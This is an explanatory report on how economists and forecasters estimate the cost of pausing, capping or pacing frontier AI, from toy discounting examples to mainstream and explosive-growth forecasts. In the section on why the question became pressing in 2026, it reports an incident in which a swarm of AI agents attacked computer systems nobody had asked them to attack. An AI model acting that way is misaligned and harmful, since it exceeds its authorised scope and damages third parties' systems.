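# Estimates of the economic cost of pausing or capping frontier AI development

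## What does it mean to price a pause or a cap on frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the research that produces their successors. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have proposed halting that research temporarily, capping the computing power it uses, or slowing it down. If AI makes economies richer, each of these proposals has an economic cost, because people go without the gains in the meantime. Estimates of that cost differ by orders of magnitude. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about what AI can do for an economy, but much of it arises because people use the words "pause" and "cost" to mean different things.

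*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development and deployment. In development, engineers design a model, train it on vast amounts of data and refine it. In deployment, the finished model runs for users, often in many copies at once, which is called inference. Both phases need compute (computing power), which in practice means thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Training takes more compute than any other part of development. Most proposals to pause or cap frontier AI restrict only development, so existing models would keep running even if a government stopped all frontier training.

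### Four kinds of restraint

A full pause, or moratorium, halts the development of models more capable than existing ones, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the research group of Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, proposes that the United States and China stop frontier research together for a limited period. The plan still leaves room for unprecedented economic growth, according to a July 2026 Semafor report, so the main loss is time.

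A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, or on the hardware that one actor may run. Compute is a convenient target because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, officials can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One mechanism they discuss would build the cap into the hardware by physically limiting the links between chips. They also warn that a fixed cap on computation allows a more capable model each year, because algorithms and chips improve.

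Pacing slows frontier development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the word to mean that companies continue training but take enough time over safeguards and let outside evaluators check them. A second form of pacing requires a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. A third limits the share of compute that a company spends on capability research, though it is often called an "AI R&D compute cap".

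A ban on autonomous systems would outlaw AI that carries out long tasks on its own but leave assistive tools legal. A programmer could still ask a model for code, but a company could not have AI agents do the whole project. Such a ban would not affect many current uses of AI, but it could prevent most of the future gain if that gain comes from automating whole jobs.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

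In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. He cited the speed at which AI now helps build AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all said they supported a slowdown, but they had no common plan for one, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). The main public objection from President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson was that China would overtake the United States, according to WBOI's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

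People were already objecting to a slowdown on economic grounds. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, wrote in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards", a post reproduced in UDN's *白宮AI「沙皇」認了！美經濟離不開人工智慧 經不起走回頭路的代價* (2025). By September 2026, he was telling laboratories frightened by their own models to "go ahead" and slow down. CNN Chile's *Esta es la verdadera razón por la que Trump pisa el acelerador* suggested that Trump's real reason for pressing on might be that the economy could not withstand a slowdown. Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026) reported that Trump worried in private about public alarm over AI jolting the markets. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in News' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings*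 (2026) that he did not expect the executives' warnings to cause market turmoil. These people were arguing about share prices and the next year or two of growth, not estimating what the world would lose if AI's benefits came later.

### Five things called "cost"

Forgone output is the extra goods and services that an economy would have produced with better AI. Economists usually measure it in gross domestic product (GDP), and the formula below adds it up.

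Lost company value is a loss to shareholders, who have a great deal at stake. The S&P 500 share index has gained nearly $33 trillion in market value since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most of it in companies tied to AI, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. But a share price reflects investors' guesses about many years of future profit, so adding lost share value to lost output counts much of the same loss twice. The two can also move in opposite directions. Maya Mikhailov, who heads the firm Savvi AI, argued in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that selling existing models is more profitable for laboratories, because they spend billions on training while most business customers use far less than the advanced models can do. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which puts its own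 model about six months behind the leaders, told WKAR that in a freeze the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market. If they are right, a pause could raise the value of a leading laboratory while the economy as a whole lost output.

The short-run shock to investment would lower GDP by reducing spending. Bloomberg Economics estimates, according to NDTV, that AI-related investment probably accounted for half of the roughly 2 percent growth in US GDP over the past year. If a pause led companies to cancel data centres, that part of demand would shrink within months, whether or not AI ever made anyone more productive. Forgone output would be small at first and larger in the years when better models would have spread through the economy.

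Forgone welfare includes benefits that GDP doesn't measure, above all health. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying medical research would cause many more such deaths. Economists convert lives into money using the value of a statistical life, which US regulators generally set at $10 million. In a Stanford GSB article (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent chance of one death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, which is more than US output per person. The same conversion applies to lives that a pause might save by lowering the risk of catastrophe, so the estimated effect of a pause on welfare can be positive or negative.

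The cost of enforcement is the expense of making sure developers comply with the restriction. Sastry and colleagues describe reporting duties for cloud providers, an international registry of AI chips, and systems that monitor what large clusters are computing. All of these need staff and equipment. They also warn of harms that would not appear in a budget, such as leaked commercial secrets, lost privacy and greater concentration of power.

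### The formula

To price forgone output, an analyst draws two paths for the economy, one without the restriction and one with it, and adds up the gap between them:

```
Cost = sum, for t = 1 to T, of  [ Y_free(t) − Y_restricted(t) ] / (1 + r)^t
```

Here Y_free(t) is output in year t without the restriction, Y_restricted(t) is output with it, T is the last year counted (the horizon), and r is the discount rate. The division converts each year's loss into its present value, which is what a future loss is worth today.

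Y_free is the counterfactual, the path the economy would have taken without the restriction. Nobody can observe it if the restriction goes ahead, so the analyst has to assume it. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) is unusually open about its assumption, which is that growth without a pause would climb gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. The post describes this as closer to what markets would predict in 2028 than to the writer's own forecast. The resulting cost estimate is no use to a reader who expects AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point to growth, however careful the rest of the model is.

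An estimate of the restricted path also needs to account for where the workers, power and capital now going into AI would go instead. A common shortcut subtracts data-centre construction from GDP growth and presents the remainder as the economy without AI. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, objects that this holds everything else fixed, when those resources would not otherwise sit idle. He is right about the long run, but some of them might well sit idle for a few quarters, which is one reason to keep the investment shock separate from forgone output.

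Faster expected growth usually goes with higher interest rates, so an analyst who assumes a large AI boom should often also assume a higher discount rate. The boom increases the estimated future losses from a pause, while the higher rate reduces their present value. Bayesian Investor predicts interest rates in 2029 of roughly 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without any regulation of AI. A loss of 100 ten years from now has a present value of about 51 at the lower rate and about 35 at the higher one.

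### A toy economy

Suppose an economy would produce 100 a year without better AI, and that AI would raise annual output once, to 108, where it would stay. Economists call this a level effect. If a restriction delays AI by one year, the economy loses 8 in the first year and nothing after that, because output is then 108 either way. Before discounting, a delay of D years to a rise of L in annual output loses L × D in total, so a three-year delay would cost 24.

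The rule does not depend on how quickly the gain arrives. If output rises from 100 to 108 over four years, by 2 a year, a one-year delay leaves it 2 lower in each of those years, for a total loss of 8 again.

Now suppose AI adds 1 percent to output every year without end, a growth effect. Without the restriction, the economy produces 101, then 102.01; with a one-year delay, it produces 100, then 101, then 102.01, always one year behind. The gap is 1 in the first year and widens by 1 percent a year after that, so the total depends on how many years the analyst counts. The table compares both cases with an economy that never gets the gain. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the present values cover an infinite number of years.

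| Case | Loss over 10 years | Loss over 50 years | Present value at 5% | Present value at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect of 8, one year late | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Level effect of 8, never | 80 | 400 | 160 | 400 |
| Growth effect of 1% a year, one year late | 10.5 | 64.5 | 25 | 100 |
| Growth effect of 1% a year, never | 56.7 | 1,511 | 525 | 5,100 |

The horizon and the discount rate hardly affect the estimated loss from a delayed level effect, but for a delayed growth effect they matter more than anything the analyst knows about AI. Lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 2 percent quadruples the loss from a delayed growth effect, and at 1 percent or below the total loss has no limit.

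Delaying a gain also costs less than losing it permanently. At a 5 percent discount rate, a one-year delay costs one twenty-first as much as never getting the gain, and this fraction is the same for both effects. (For a delay of D years at discount rate r, the fraction is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^D, or about 39 percent for ten years at 5 percent.) Presenting a forecast of AI's total value as the cost of a one-year pause therefore overstates that cost about twentyfold.

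The growth rows assume that the economy stays a year behind permanently. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause and developers caught up afterwards, the gap would close and the loss would be finite even without discounting.

### Three choices behind every estimate

Estimating the cost of a pause or cap starts with how much AI would have added to the economy without it, and whether AI would have raised the level of output or its growth rate. Published forecasts of these effects vary widely.

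An analyst must then decide how much of the gain the restriction stops. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks what a year of restraint would cost if frontier training stopped but everyone could still use the best existing models, adjust them with modest amounts of compute, write better software around them and reorganise companies to suit them. He had not seen a great analysis of this. The answer could change the toy result a good deal, since a one-year halt to training costs 2 units if existing models would deliver 6 of the 8 on schedule. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that most business customers do not use the newest models, which suggests that existing models could deliver much of the gain. But he was describing customers today, and this is weak evidence of what they would do with much better models in five years. Bayesian Investor includes a different partial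 offset, in which a 90 percent cut in training spending makes compute cheaper and so encourages more inference.

The remaining choice is how long the pause or cap should last. The period written into a law or a company pledge can differ widely from the delay it causes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model built at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before each improved AI model can help with AI research delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This delay is longer than the waiting period because the rule applies again to every improvement.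 Lifland stresses that these medians are highly uncertain. If output followed capability with a constant lag, the six-week delay would cost the toy economy with L = 8 about 0.05, and the waiting period would cost it between 2.3 and 3.3 (own arithmetic).

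## What would a year's delay cost on mainstream growth forecasts?

The best-known forecasts of AI's economic effects estimate how much richer AI will make a country, usually the United States, over the next five or ten years. They don't include a pause, so anyone who wants the cost of a delay has to calculate it from them. On these forecasts, a one-year delay would cost the United States, which now produces a little over $30 trillion a year, about $0.4 trillion to $11 trillion (own arithmetic). Many of the forecasters use much the same formula, which makes it fairly easy to see where they disagree.

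### From tasks to productivity

Economists often treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or recording a patient's vital signs, and estimate how much cheaper AI makes them. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, adds up the savings using a version of Hulten's theorem: when a task becomes cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the cost saving times the task's share of total spending. If contract review took up 1 percent of spending and became 10 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.1 percent. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. The calculation needs four inputs:

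```
TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI
         × share of those tasks worth automating
         × average cost saving
         × labour's share of costs
```

The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent over a decade. Acemoglu took his inputs from earlier research. According to MIT Sloan, he concluded that AI could replace or assist nearly 20 percent of tasks in the US labour market, but that companies could profitably use it for only about a quarter of those, or about 5 percent of all tasks, because the cost of putting AI in may exceed the benefit for the rest. The estimate combines that 5 percent with an average cost saving of 27 percent and labour's share of costs, which is a little over half.

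Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* puts their inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
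| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gap builds up because the formula multiplies its inputs, even though no single change to them looks extreme. If the inputs are changed one at a time (own arithmetic), raising exposure from 20 to 60 percent triples Acemoglu's gain to 2.0 percent. Adding Aghion and Bunel's share of tasks worth automating raises it to 4.3 percent, and adding their cost saving raises it to 6.4 percent. The labour share hardly matters.

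Aghion and Bunel started from ratings of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do with extra software built around it. They estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and expected the boost to fade unless AI also automated research (reported in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

Economists have since revised the 2024 figures in both directions. Acemoglu's first draft estimated a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.71 percent over ten years, or less than 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn because they have no objective measure of success. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) notes that this is a ten-year total, not an annual rate, and people still confuse the two. For the published version, MIT's *What do we know about the economics of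 AI?* reports a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also attracts investment.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on comparable past technologies. Karger and colleagues report the resulting gain as 1.5 percent of GDP by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. In 2024, the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. In 2025, it estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the most exposed countries.

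Data on how people use AI lead to a much larger revision. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, keeps the theorem and roughly the same scope, 18 to 20 percent of wages, but changes the speed-up on each task. Laboratory experiments find that people work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, whereas usage data from Anthropic suggest 9 to 12 times. This raises the estimated gain from 0.06 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 1.2. The higher estimate is probably too generous, because people use chatbots for the tasks chatbots do well, and the time saved on those tasks is weak evidence of how much AI would save on the tasks people still do themselves.

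### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's own economists heavily discount the company's usage data. Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, imply that people work almost five times as fast with AI, but *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts with a gain of 35 to 57 percent on each task done with AI, in line with field trials. The paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, models the US economy up to 2030 under three scenarios.

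The model compares an economy with AI to the same economy without it, which grows at 2 percent a year. AI affects some share of all tasks, people use it for some share of the times those tasks come up, and each use lowers the cost by a certain amount. Multiplying these together, and then by labour's 60 percent share of income, gives the TFP gain, much as in Acemoglu's formula. In the middle scenario the calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The last number is a logarithm and corresponds to a 57 percent productivity gain.)

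GDP then rises by more than TFP because, when AI takes over a task completely, companies want more capital and the economy builds it. Displaced office workers look for jobs in occupations that AI doesn't affect, and some are unemployed while they search. Korinek and colleagues assume that different kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another (cheap legal drafting doesn't make up for a shortage of electricians, for example), so the tasks that people still do hold output back.

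| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

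These scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. By 2030, that share would have to reach 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme scenario therefore needs a more than twentyfold rise in three and a half years (own arithmetic). According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, it would probably also need AI systems that improve themselves, which is one of the developments that advocates of a pause most want to prevent.

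The results also depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain falls to 21 percent if the supply of capital responds slowly, and rises to 43 percent if capital is unlimited at the current return. The gain in the substantial scenario varies less, from 6.4 to 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues assumed that supply is fairly responsive, more so than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, because investors around the world can finance data centres and builders can finish them in a year or two.

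The scenarios leave out robots that could do physical work, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They also leave out most of the ways AI research could speed up AI itself, so even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030. Both omissions make the estimated gains too small. Including other missing factors, namely business cycles, financial crises, falling demand after layoffs and catastrophic risks, would mostly reduce the gains.

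As an AI company, Anthropic has an obvious interest in numbers that make AI look important. It also supplied some of the data, and the economists used Claude as a research and writing assistant. But the equations are public, anyone can change the inputs in an online tool, and the modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu was among the outside economists who commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask any of them to endorse it. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The scenarios show what a given belief about AI implies for GDP, but they provide very little evidence for that belief.

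### What forecasters expect

A survey by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities comes closer to a forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Respondents predicted US growth based on their own expectations for AI, then again assuming rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days.

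The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over each five-year period.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and a moderate scenario 47 percent. Even in the moderate scenario, AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. The economists expected AI to improve a great deal but growth to hardly change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists their reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, chips and data centres take years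 to build, and an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration would offset part of the gain.

The median economist expects 3.3 percent growth in the survey's rapid scenario, while the Anthropic model yields 15.4 percent in its extreme scenario. Yet the survey's AI is in some ways more capable, since it includes robots. Timing explains part of the gap, because the survey averages growth over five years and the AI arrives near the end of them. But the economists still expect only 3.5 percent two decades later. They were far from certain about that forecast, with a typical range from 1 to 7 percent.

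How researchers ask the question may matter too. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Under the model, their answers imply median growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about growth directly, the median was 2.4 percent a year. The surveys polled different people at different times, and the first figure is for a single year while the second is a five-year average. Still, much of the disagreement about AI and growth could arise because most people never work out what their expectations about AI imply for growth.

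Only 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, but weighting their answers to correct for experience and continent made little difference. The low response rate is a greater concern for the 52 AI experts, because the researchers did not reweight their answers.

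### Turning a forecast into the cost of a year

In the toy economy, a one-year delay cost as much as one year of the full gain, however gradually the gain arrived. If the gain is still growing when the count stops, the losses add up to the gain in the last year counted. If a pause delayed all of AI's gains by exactly one year, a scenario with output 8.3 percent higher in 2030 would imply a total loss through 2030 of about 8.3 percent of a year's output. Any gain that arrived before the pause should be subtracted from that total.

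Anthropic's three scenarios put US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion, in 2025 prices. All three imply GDP of about $33.5 trillion without AI. Applying that same base to the other forecasts makes them comparable. Every dollar figure in this table is this report's own calculation, and none of the forecasters estimated the cost of a pause.

| Forecast | Output gain from AI | Cost of a one-year delay |
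|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 1.1–1.6% | $0.4–0.5 trillion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, by 2035 | 1.5% | $0.5 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel, over ten years, TFP only | 6.8% | $2.3 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, by 2030 | 1.6% | $0.5 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, by 2030 | 8.3% | $2.8 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, by 2030 | 32.4% | $10.9 trillion |
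| Karger and colleagues, economists, by 2030 | 2.5% | $0.8 trillion |
| Karger and colleagues, economists if AI progress is rapid, by 2030 | 6.5% | $2.2 trillion |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts if AI progress is rapid, by 2030 | 8.6% | $2.9 trillion |

Survey respondents forecast total growth, not AI's contribution to it. The survey rows therefore assume that AI accounts for the difference, over five years, between the respondents' forecasts and the 2.0 percent growth that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. But the 2.0 percent forecasts may already include some growth from AI, and the respondents may have been optimistic for other reasons.

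These figures overstate the cost of a pause in frontier development. Delaying every gain by a year would require companies to stop adopting existing models too, whereas a frontier pause would let that adoption continue. In the substantial scenario, delaying AI capabilities by a year while adoption stays on schedule loses about half as much productivity as delaying both (own arithmetic from the published curves). The true fraction could be higher, since better models presumably encourage adoption.

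GDP also counts the machines that companies have to build before they get the gains. Korinek and colleagues put the capital stock at 3.5 times annual output, and in the substantial scenario it is 13.8 percent larger by 2030. That is about $16 trillion of additional investment (own arithmetic), more than all the extra output the economy would produce by then. Unless foreign investors paid for much of it, Americans would consume less before 2030 in order to consume more later. A delay would postpone the investment along with the gains, so households would lose less in these years than the fall in GDP suggests, and they might not lose anything.

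Stopping the count at the start of 2030, the date the scenario figures describe, by contrast lowers the estimated cost, because output is still pulling away from the no-AI path. If growth continued at the final year's rate, counting to the start of 2031 would add about $0.1 trillion to the cost in the modest scenario, $1.3 trillion in the substantial one and $6.5 trillion in the extreme one (own arithmetic). The end date therefore hardly matters in the modest scenario, but the extreme scenario's $10.9 trillion depends heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice of date.

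### Where the spread comes from

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions, but it understates the gap between its two main examples. It describes the 18 percent growth in a scenario by Anton Korinek, who is also lead author on the Anthropic paper, as 25 times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent. However, Korinek's figure is an annual rate and Acemoglu's is a ten-year total. Assuming 2 percent growth without AI, Acemoglu has AI adding about 0.07 percentage points a year and Korinek's scenario about 16, which is more than 200 times as much (own arithmetic).

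Acemoglu and Korinek make different assumptions about hard tasks. Acemoglu expects AI to do well where success is easy to check, as in transcribing audio, and to contribute little where success depends on context, as in diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. Much of the economy consists of such context-dependent work. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuum and expects AI to handle gradually harder tasks as models improve. In the task formula, they disagree about exposure and the saving on each task. If Acemoglu is right, a pause would cost less, because the models it delayed could not do much of the context-dependent work.

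Forecasters also disagree about how fast institutions can adopt AI. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, according to AI Frontiers, but a hospital that wants to use it has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state licensing boards. Goldman Sachs expects investment to overcome such obstacles and forecasts 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while the OECD's models barely reach 0.5. If the OECD is right, slow adoption is what limits growth, and a year without new frontier models would cost little because most companies would still be adopting the existing ones.

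The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that this second disagreement matters more than people usually assume. Differences over what a given improvement in AI would do to the economy explained most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes, while differences over how fast AI will improve explained less. Evidence on adoption has so far been mixed. AI Frontiers judged in May 2026 that the sceptics were ahead, partly because Census data showed AI use below 10 percent in most sectors. Korinek and colleagues, also using Census data, estimated that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. These figures don't measure how much of a firm's work AI does.

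The remaining assumption is about whether AI can automate research, which the task formula doesn't cover. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu's paper excludes this possibility from the start, when even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds very little by 2030, because new ideas take decades to accumulate and physical work slows the research down. They also assume that better research doesn't make AI better at automating tasks. Models of explosive growth drop that assumption, which makes the cost of a lost year far larger.

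## How large is the loss if AI would make growth explosive?

Explosive growth means that output grows by at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At that pace the world economy would double in under three years and become a thousand times larger in about 26. Mainstream forecasts are far lower, largely because they leave out a feedback loop in which the output AI produces pays for more AI. If the loop works, a one-year delay could cost far more than the $0.4 trillion to $11 trillion that mainstream forecasts imply, and by some measures the loss has no upper limit. The economists who model explosive growth don't estimate the cost of a delay, so every delay cost below is this report's own calculation.

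### How growth could feed on itself

Savings can pay for more machines but not for more people. If a company doubles its machines without hiring anyone, some machines soon stand idle, so each new one adds less than the last. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that population used to grow along with output. For most of the last 10,000 years, richer societies could feed more people, who produced more goods and had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. Higher output stopped leading to more people when richer families began to have fewer children.

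AI that could do a worker's whole job would restore the link. Output would pay for the chips and electricity to run more AI workers, who would produce more output. Some of those workers would do research that made all the others more productive.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes this loop with two equations from semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, research drives growth, but ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

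```
Output:            Y = A × K^β
Growth rate of A:  proportional to  A^(−φ) × I^λ
```

Here A is the level of technology, K is everything investment can add to (including AI workers), and I is the amount invested in research. The higher φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find, and the higher λ is, the more extra research spending speeds up progress. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output.

Whether growth accelerates depends on what happens when all the inputs double. For technology to keep improving at a steady rate, A^φ has to rise in step with I^λ, so A rises in proportion to I^(λ/φ). Research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggests that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States, which means that doubling research spending eventually improves technology by about 25 percent. If β is 1, doubling K also doubles output directly, so twice the inputs produce two and a half times the output.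 The economy can then more than double its inputs in the next round. In general, growth accelerates if

```
λ/φ + β > 1
```

With λ/φ at 0.32, the condition holds if β exceeds 0.68, so doubling every machine and AI worker only has to raise output by a little more than 60 percent.

Acceleration can still take a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise such an economy as one where the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to a power c, with c above 1. If c is 1.32, each doubling of output takes about a fifth less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite after roughly five times the first doubling time (own arithmetic). An economy that starts out doubling every ten years would get there in about 50 years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equations must fail before then.

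Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would exceed 30 percent a year if building an AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of income that the economy saves. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, commonly estimated at 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, such a worker would cost about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20 percent would be enough. But the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and if it is ten times higher, the economy would have to save its entire income, at least until chips became cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of huge demand on chip prices.

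Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic literature on full automation and likewise found that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

### How much of the work would AI have to do?

These arguments assume that AI can replace workers across the economy. If it can automate only some work, the size of the loss depends heavily on how well AI's work can make up for a shortage of human work.

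Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, money can buy whatever research needs, and AI work can always substitute for human work. Then β passes 0.68 once AI has taken over about 47 percent of labour's tasks (own arithmetic). In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much lower threshold by modelling research on chips and algorithms separately. Better chips and algorithms make AI workers cheaper and more capable, and those workers then help improve chips and algorithms further. Higher output also pays for more research.

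In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their model, the same economists put the threshold for explosive growth at 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other research. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

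The 13 percent figure depends on the assumption that a shortage of human work never holds output back, which even Davidson and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

Human work does limit output in *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from the research institute Epoch AI. Investment pays for chips and for research on chips and algorithms, which increases the supply of useful computing power. Using more of that power for training widens the range of tasks AI can do, while using more for inference puts more "digital workers" on each of those tasks. Output rises, and some of it is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner, who knows in advance how AI will develop, chooses the investment that makes people best off over time.

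In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) ran the model and found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it could do 50 to 70 percent. They then made investors uncertain about AI's future, reduced the return on research and prevented displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

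The growth in *GATE* comes entirely from adding digital workers. In the model, AI improves no technology except AI itself, which leaves out one of the strongest reasons to expect explosive growth. On the other hand, the model treats physical and office tasks alike and omits shortages of training data.

The model is a poor guide to timing. With its default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. A gap this large probably means that the model is missing something important, though investors may also be badly underestimating AI, as Potlogea and Ho partly suspect. The model is more useful as evidence that moderate bottlenecks don't rule out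 very fast growth.

### What one lost year costs

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and would grow by 30 percent a year, entirely because of AI. Without a delay, it would produce 130, 169 and about 220 over the next three years. With a one-year delay, it would produce 100, 130 and 169. Output in each year would be 23 percent lower than without the delay (1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23), or 21.5 percent lower if ordinary growth of 2 percent continued during the delay. If AI would instead make the economy grow by 100 percent a year, the delay would halve output in each year. If growth accelerated rather than holding steady, the percentage gap would widen every year.

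As with the mainstream forecasts, the losses add up to the total rise in output from today to the last year counted. Over ten years, output would rise from 100 to 1,379, so the loss is 1,279, or almost 13 years of today's output. For the United States, that is about $400 trillion. Over 20 years, the loss is 189 years of today's output.

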